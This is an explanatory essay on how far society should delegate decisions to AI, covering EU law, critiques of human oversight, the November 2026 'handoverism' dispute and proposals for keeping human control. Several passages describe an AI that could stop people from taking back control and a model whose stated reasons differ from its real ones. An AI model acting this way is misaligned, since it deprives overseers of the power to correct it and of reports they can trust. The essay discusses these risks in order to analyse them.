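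The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the makers of AI. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. The directive covers only injury, damage to property and lost data, so it won't help someone who was unfairly refused a loan.

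### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

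The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid. A bank could ask an employee to approve every rejection a computer proposed, then argue that a person made the decision. *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum article by a technology executive, describes how, in ordinary business, AI may already have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and made one choice the default by the time a credit officer or recruiter approves a decision.

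The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender rejected her loan application, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. In this case, a low score led to rejection almost every time.

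Under the ruling, the score's actual influence on a decision matters more than who signs it. If a lender rejects 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, Article 22 probably still applies to the score even if an employee signs each decision. If it rejects 60 after looking at each person's income and explanation, it's much less clear whether Article 22 applies, because the court didn't set a percentage. A lender could find its own figure by recording how often its staff depart from the score. In February 2025, the court held in a second case that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough.

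These rules may loosen. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating explicitly that a company can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that permits more automated decisions as long as people can contest them. The law keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

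Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The amount of oversight depends on the risk and the setting, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other biological features, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

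These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until December 2027, someone in the EU who loses a job opportunity because of an algorithm has to rely mainly on the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws.

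### Whether required oversight works

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that most rest on an unsupported assumption that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments had found that people often can't, and that they sometimes override good advice or apply it unevenly. Later experiments with doctors found similar problems.

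More seriously, Green argues that these policies can make things worse by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm to assess criminal defendants can tell critics that a judge makes the final decision. This makes the algorithm seem safer without improving it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can also blame the judge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

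Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In Utah, this would mean testing whether physicians catch the AI's mistakes, for example by mixing in prescriptions known to be wrong. The proposal would also delay useful systems, and the public might have little interest in reviewing something as minor as acne cream.

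The best defence of human involvement is that a person can listen to an objection and reconsider a decision, which matters even if people are no more accurate than AI. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to challenge AI decisions and connect it to due process, the principle that authorities must treat people fairly when deciding their rights. If a system confuses two people with the same name, the person affected can explain the mistake to an official, who can look at evidence the system may have had no way to receive and change the result.

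Reviewers are also more useful for hearing appeals than for routinely approving decisions. If an AI is wrong in 2% of all cases, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, the ratio only has to exceed about 2.3. The person appealing has also identified the case and often explains what they think went wrong. Green's evidence that people are bad at supervising algorithms is therefore a weaker argument against appeals, though it still applies if the official defers to the AI again.

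The other part of the defence is responsibility. A person can owe someone an explanation, admit a mistake and lose their job over it, and an AI can't do any of these in the same sense. But it is fair to hold someone responsible only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. A physician who reviews each acne case before the prescription goes out may meet that condition. A physician whose licence number appears on hundreds of prescriptions they never saw is much less likely to meet it, although they could reasonably answer for the rules the AI follows and how often anyone checks its work.

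## Who should decide how far to rely on AI

A physician can fairly be held responsible for the rules an AI follows only if someone has decided how much risk patients should bear, and test results cannot settle that question. For example, in a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. Driverless cars would kill 60, with 30 in cars and 30 on foot. Switching would save 40 lives a year, but ten more pedestrians would die, many of whom had never chosen to ride in a driverless car. Even if the forecast were perfect, the city would still have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, who should compensate the families, and who would have the authority to take the cars off the road.

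### The argument for delegation

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others think about this. Once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, they reason, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. For some kind of decision, AI makes fewer deadly mistakes than people.
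2. If people keep making that decision, some people will die who would otherwise have lived.
3. Anyone who knowingly allows avoidable deaths needs a good justification.
4. A preference for human judgment is not a good enough justification by itself.
5. Society should therefore delegate the decision unless someone gives a better reason not to.

Supporters usually point to driverless cars, and Waymo's crash record makes these cars a good example. Delaying their use can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled many possible futures for American roads. In their simulations, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect, sometimes hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The model assumed that the cars would keep improving, which isn't guaranteed.

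The argument is strong, but it supports only a modest conclusion. It covers one kind of decision at a time, and it puts the burden of proof on those who would refuse to rely on AI. They may still have good reasons, and the argument doesn't show that an AI should decide how to weigh a pedestrian's death against a passenger's.

### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not give someone a right to rule them. He accepts that political questions can have right answers and that some people know these answers better than others do. His objection is to the claim to power: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a nutritionist may know that a neighbour eats badly, but has no right to control what the neighbour eats.

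Estlund argues that people can have political authority only if every reasonable point of view could accept the justification for it, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An AI with an excellent record wouldn't end that disagreement, because two citizens could agree that it forecasts unemployment better than any economist and still disagree about whether it gives enough weight to liberty or the poor.

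The best reply uses another part of Estlund's theory. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. Estlund thinks the passenger must obey even without having agreed to, because refusing to agree would be wrong. Similarly, if an AI could save many more people by directing ambulances after an earthquake, a driver might be wrong to ignore it. Joseph Raz defends a broader view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that an authority is legitimate for people who would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by deciding for themselves. But he makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well, such as whom to marry.

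This reply works for limited authority. The flight attendant's authority ends once the passengers are safe, and it never extends to how they should vote. Legislatures also grant authority to experts, as when they let a central bank set interest rates. An AI's superior knowledge could be a good reason for a legislature to do the same, but the authority would come from the legislature, which could take it back.

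### Reasons that people can challenge

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in making it and understand it. "Algocracy" is his word for government by algorithm. If nobody can follow how an algorithm reaches its decisions, people can do neither, even if the decisions are good. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, but doubts that either would fully solve the problem. For instance, human reviewers are of little use if they can't follow the system either.

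Defenders of AI can reply that human decisions are often opaque too. A judge may give one reason for a sentence but be swayed by another, and the defendant can't spend an hour questioning the judge about it. A language model could answer a benefits claimant's questions for an hour in the claimant's own language, and few benefits offices could afford to have their staff do the same.

However, the model's explanation may not be the real reason for its decision. An agency could test this by taking 200 rejected claims for which the AI's stated reason was undeclared income, removing the income from the files and running the claims again. If the AI still rejected 60 of them without giving another reason, the explanation those 60 people had received was at best incomplete, and they could have disproved it and still been rejected. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest against systems that nobody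 has tested in this way, and against decisions too complicated for such a test.

### Dependence on a few companies

If most institutions use models from the same few companies, some influence over their decisions shifts from many people to those companies. Suppose AI helps settle ten million close decisions a year, such as which applicant to interview, and one company's model handles 40% of them. An update that changes the outcome in 2% of that model's cases would change 80,000 decisions, while a biased manager might change a few dozen.

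Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to this kind of concentration in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticises the plan for well-intentioned AI companies to race ahead and make powerful AI safe before less careful rivals build it. Some people present the plan in openly nationalist terms and others in thoughtful ones, but in his view both versions involve a small group deciding that it can be trusted with the power.

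In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about governments as well as companies. He points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate. If AI can do the work of all three, a government may no longer need to bargain with its people, even if it still holds elections. When many clerks share a task, they can each make different mistakes, but some of them can also refuse an unlawful order.

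Society already relies on a few suppliers of some kinds of judgment, and this can be dangerous. Three agencies issue the great majority of the world's credit ratings, and all three gave top ratings to mortgage investments that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Governments can limit any one AI company's power by requiring public bodies to use several suppliers and to be able to switch between them. Because models often share errors, this would do more to prevent domination than to prevent mistakes. Ball also argues against spreading power as widely as possible, since that could let any malicious person do great harm. He prefers to have powerful institutions check each other, which is reasonable, though he works for one of the companies that would need checking.

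### Authority that is hard to take back

Delegation to AI can become permanent without anyone choosing that. As staff leave or lose their skills, an agency may become unable to resume the work. A legislature could make each grant of authority expire after two years unless it votes to renew it, but letting a grant expire would be hard without people who could take over. The legislature would have to keep paying those people, which would use up some of the savings from AI.

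The concern is much greater with superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people at almost everything. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo criticises "handoverism", the view that humanity should let such an AI direct its future. She can't see what democracy would mean in that world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the right values. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that. A mistake might be impossible to correct, because an AI powerful enough to run the world could presumably stop people from taking back control.

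Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, gives the best reply, although he doesn't want a handover either. He notes that some delegation is already routine, as when a programmer leaves a coding agent to work alone. He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to a handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. So someone who wants superintelligence but rejects a handover needs to explain how people would stay in charge of it. Refusing to delegate can also do irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient whom a better diagnosis would have saved. But a country that waits a year can still delegate later, while handing over everything may be permanent.

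### The dispute of November 2026

These arguments became public in November 2026, when several AI executives said that people should stay in charge and Axios reported that many at Anthropic disagreed. Press accounts mixed anonymous claims with quotations, and the two don't deserve equal trust.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
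| Anthropic's vision was a "utopia ruled by god in a box" | A slide several years old that emerged in a lawsuit |
| People should hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI | Amodei, in an interview in February 2026 |
| Society should not accept a "handover" to AI | Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, on 22 November |
| People should have "agency over the future" | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November |
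| It is "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will | Amodei, on 25 November |

Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic. Altman said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Ball had named this view the "silent consensus" before Axios published its report. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, he describes a belief in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the main force directing society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "people share the intuition that it is inevitable". People who expect this handover may dread it, so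 counting them wouldn't show how many want it. Ball rejects the belief, and notes that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected far more unemployment by now. He concedes that he may be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

Amodei responded to the Axios report the same day, and Axios stood by it. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

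Both Axios and Amodei could be right. Axios's sources described a view that humanity should give up "some decision-making power", while Amodei denied the much stronger claim that he wants people to "surrender human free will". He could sincerely reject that claim while some of his staff held the weaker view, and Axios doesn't say how many do. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, thinks the denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from other Anthropic leaders' more explicit statements.

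Some of the quotations also sound more alarming without their context. The Straits Times reports that in 2024 Amodei predicted AI systems "will be the leaders, and they'll be ordering humans" around. Mills gives more of the passage, in which Amodei was talking about research laboratories, not about who will run the country. An AI there might direct the work as a professor now directs graduate students, which would still be a big change.

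The executives' stated positions are similar. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing over governance. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control but don't build different products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with Amodei on this criticism. These executives all sell AI and compete with each other, so their statements are weak evidence of what their companies will do.

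### When tasks add up to governing

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, gives Amodei's examples of tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. The distinction is useful for a single task, but many small tasks given to AI can add up to a public policy.

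The town of Leonia, New Jersey, lost some control of its streets to navigation apps and had trouble regaining it, though no app company had set out to run the town's traffic. Each app only gave drivers the fastest route, but the apps sent so many commuters through Leonia that in 2018 the town closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour. A court later struck down the ban.

Delegating a task to an AI is closer to letting it govern when the AI decides some of the aims as well as carrying them out, and when the people affected can't go elsewhere. It also matters whether those who delegated the task can take it back.

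| Delegated work | Who sets the aim | Whom it affects | How people could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving one passenger | The passenger | The passenger and others on the road | End the ride |
| Designing a cancer drug | Researchers | Patients, after trials | Refuse to approve the drug |
| Routing every car in a city | Mostly the software company | Residents of every street | Pass and enforce a local law |
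| Deciding all claims for a benefit | The legislature, or the AI where the law is vague | Claimants, who have no other office to go to | Hire and train staff |
| Distributing a country's income | The AI, perhaps guided by human values | Everyone | Unclear |

An AI given the task of deciding benefits claims can also end up making policy. Suppose a law gives money to people in "severe hardship", and an AI decides a million claims a year, 5% of which reasonable officials would disagree about. By settling those 50,000 claims consistently, the AI in effect writes the definition that the legislature left out. Officials do this now, but in many different ways, and their managers can argue with them. The legislature could limit the AI's role in making policy by defining hardship more precisely, or by having a public body publish and approve the AI's interpretation.

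Distributing income is a harder case for Amodei. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* suggested an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei presented this as one possibility and said that the rules might derive from human values. Even so, deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and would be hard to call a task.

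Amodei's list of tasks includes writing software, but he wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models with full autonomy. He didn't say how much autonomy would be safe. Software that determines how the next AI will behave could affect every decision people later delegate to that AI.

### What the public would leave to AI

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Majorities thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), looking for financial crimes and fraud in benefit claims (70% each), developing medicines (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in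 love.

People seem to draw the line partly where Raz did, around matters they want to decide for themselves. High stakes alone don't rule AI out for them, since they accept a role for it with criminal suspects, where a mistake can ruin a life. But respondents were asked whether AI should play a role, not whether it should make the decision. Someone who wants software to flag suspicious claims may be horrified if it stops a family's payments before a person has reviewed the case. The survey is therefore decent evidence of where Americans would accept AI's help in mid-2025, but weak evidence of where they would let it decide.

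In experiments reported in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked machines making life-and-death decisions in medicine, driving, law and the military, even when the outcomes were good. They minded less when the machine only advised. People now have much more experience with AI, so their views may have changed.

In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and most respondents had probably thought little about the question. Williams quotes Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support a handover. That is one person's impression, not a survey, but if it is roughly right, the people building and studying AI are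 an unrepresentative group to leave the decision to.

Public opinion about relying on AI matters because it bears on consent. If a government gave AI decisions that most people wanted humans to make, it would owe them a better explanation than error rates. But public opinion can't settle the matter alone, because majorities can be wrong about risks and unfair to minorities.

### Ways to decide

Societies have several ways of deciding how much authority to give to AI, and each leaves something out.

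| Procedure | Who decides | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Buyers | Quick, and people can choose differently | Ignores people who are affected but aren't buyers |
| Professional bodies | Practitioners | Know the work in detail | May protect their members' jobs |
| Regulators | Appointed officials | Can demand evidence and withdraw approval | Often depend on companies' data |
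| Legislation | Elected representatives | Binds everyone and can settle who pays for errors | Slow, and open to lobbying |
| Citizens' assemblies | People chosen by lot | Ordinary people get time to learn and argue | Usually can only recommend |

Markets work well when the buyer bears most of the risk. A person who asks an AI to plan a holiday can try a different AI next year. In breast screening, the clinic buys the software, but the woman being screened bears the harm of a missed cancer and may not know which software read her scan.

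Professional bodies can notice problems that buyers can't, as when Utah's medical board pointed out that renewing a prescription is also a chance to adjust the dose. But a board of doctors who stand to lose work to AI also has a conflict of interest. Regulators can be more detached, but they make value judgments in technical language. For example, the pass mark in IDx-DR's trial allowed the system to miss almost 15 of every 100 patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease. Someone had to decide that this was good enough, and few patients are likely to know the figure.

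Legislatures have the best claim to settle such questions for everyone, but they may act too late. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses. A legislature can reduce this risk by writing laws that don't depend on what AI can do at the time. For example, it could require any AI that replaces a licensed professional to pass an independent test, and let a regulator update the test. AI can also influence voters and legislators. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes campaigners using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters.

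In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. National assemblies have had mixed results. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, an assembly of 150 citizens made proposals on climate change, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly would have even less power to get its recommendations adopted.

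Chance also affects small assemblies. If 55% of the public would support a policy after studying it, an assembly of 100 people drawn at random would still have about an 18% chance of not producing a majority for it. A second assembly could check a close result. Whoever briefs the members also has influence, and members who used an AI to study the subject might adopt its views as readily as the analysts in the farming trial did.

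An assembly may be most useful for value judgments, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer. A regulator could then turn the assembly's answer into a pass mark for the AI. A legislature would still need to say who can withdraw the AI's authority. Otherwise, each institution can leave the responsibility to another. Rhodes (2026) complains in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace.

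### When the seller supplies the evidence

Much of the evidence these procedures rely on comes from the companies that sell AI. Waymo's employees analysed its crashes, Anthropic reported Claude's score on freelance projects, and OpenAI measured its own agents. The companies often have the best data, and their findings may well be right, but research in medicine gives a reason for caution. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of drug and device studies, found that those paid for by manufacturers were about 27% more likely to report favourable results on how well the product worked.

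Honest researchers can produce this pattern if companies choose which results to publish. Suppose an AI is no better than doctors, and each trial has a 5% chance of making it look better by luck. A company that runs ten trials has about a 40% chance of getting at least one trial that favors the AI. If it publishes only that trial, readers can't tell that the AI is no better. Companies could avoid this by registering every trial before it starts, as drug makers often must. A regulator could go further by choosing the tester and charging the company for the work, so that the tester doesn't depend on pleasing the company.

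A company may also know that its evidence is incomplete. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) notes that Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Companies list many remote risks when they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic plans to be careless. But if investors need that warning, so do the hospitals and agencies that use Anthropic's models.

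### How much time institutions have

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for reforming institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who would leave things as they are. They think AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations, which will change more slowly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

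If they are right, legislatures and regulators have some time to prepare, and open-ended decisions are the wrong ones to delegate first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi similarly reject the idea that AI will allow bureaucracies to run without people.

The strongest evidence against Kapoor and colleagues comes from AI companies. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, so at least one organisation has changed very fast. But a software company run by AI enthusiasts can change faster than a court or a hospital. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. Building up a regulator's staff or a hospital's backup plan would help whether or not they are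 right, but those reforms may not be ready in time if AI improves itself much faster than they expect.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). The day before, the government's AI Security Institute had written to warn him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

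Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for people to be able to intervene, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. Agreement will be difficult. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the same meeting.

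If control in this principle means that a person approves every decision, the principle would rule out driverless cars and software that reports normal mammograms without human review. If it means that people set the aims and can stop the system, the principle would allow a great deal of delegation, and Amodei could probably sign it. The looser meaning is more practical, but it would require people who know enough to tell when to stop a system and enough trained staff to manage without it.

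Burnham's principle also does not specify which humans should have control. An AI that obeys its manufacturer or a dictator is under human control, but the patients, claimants and pedestrians affected by its decisions might have no more say than if the AI ruled by itself. Independent checks would help them only if someone outside the company could act on the results, so the compact would need to specify who can order a company to switch a system off.
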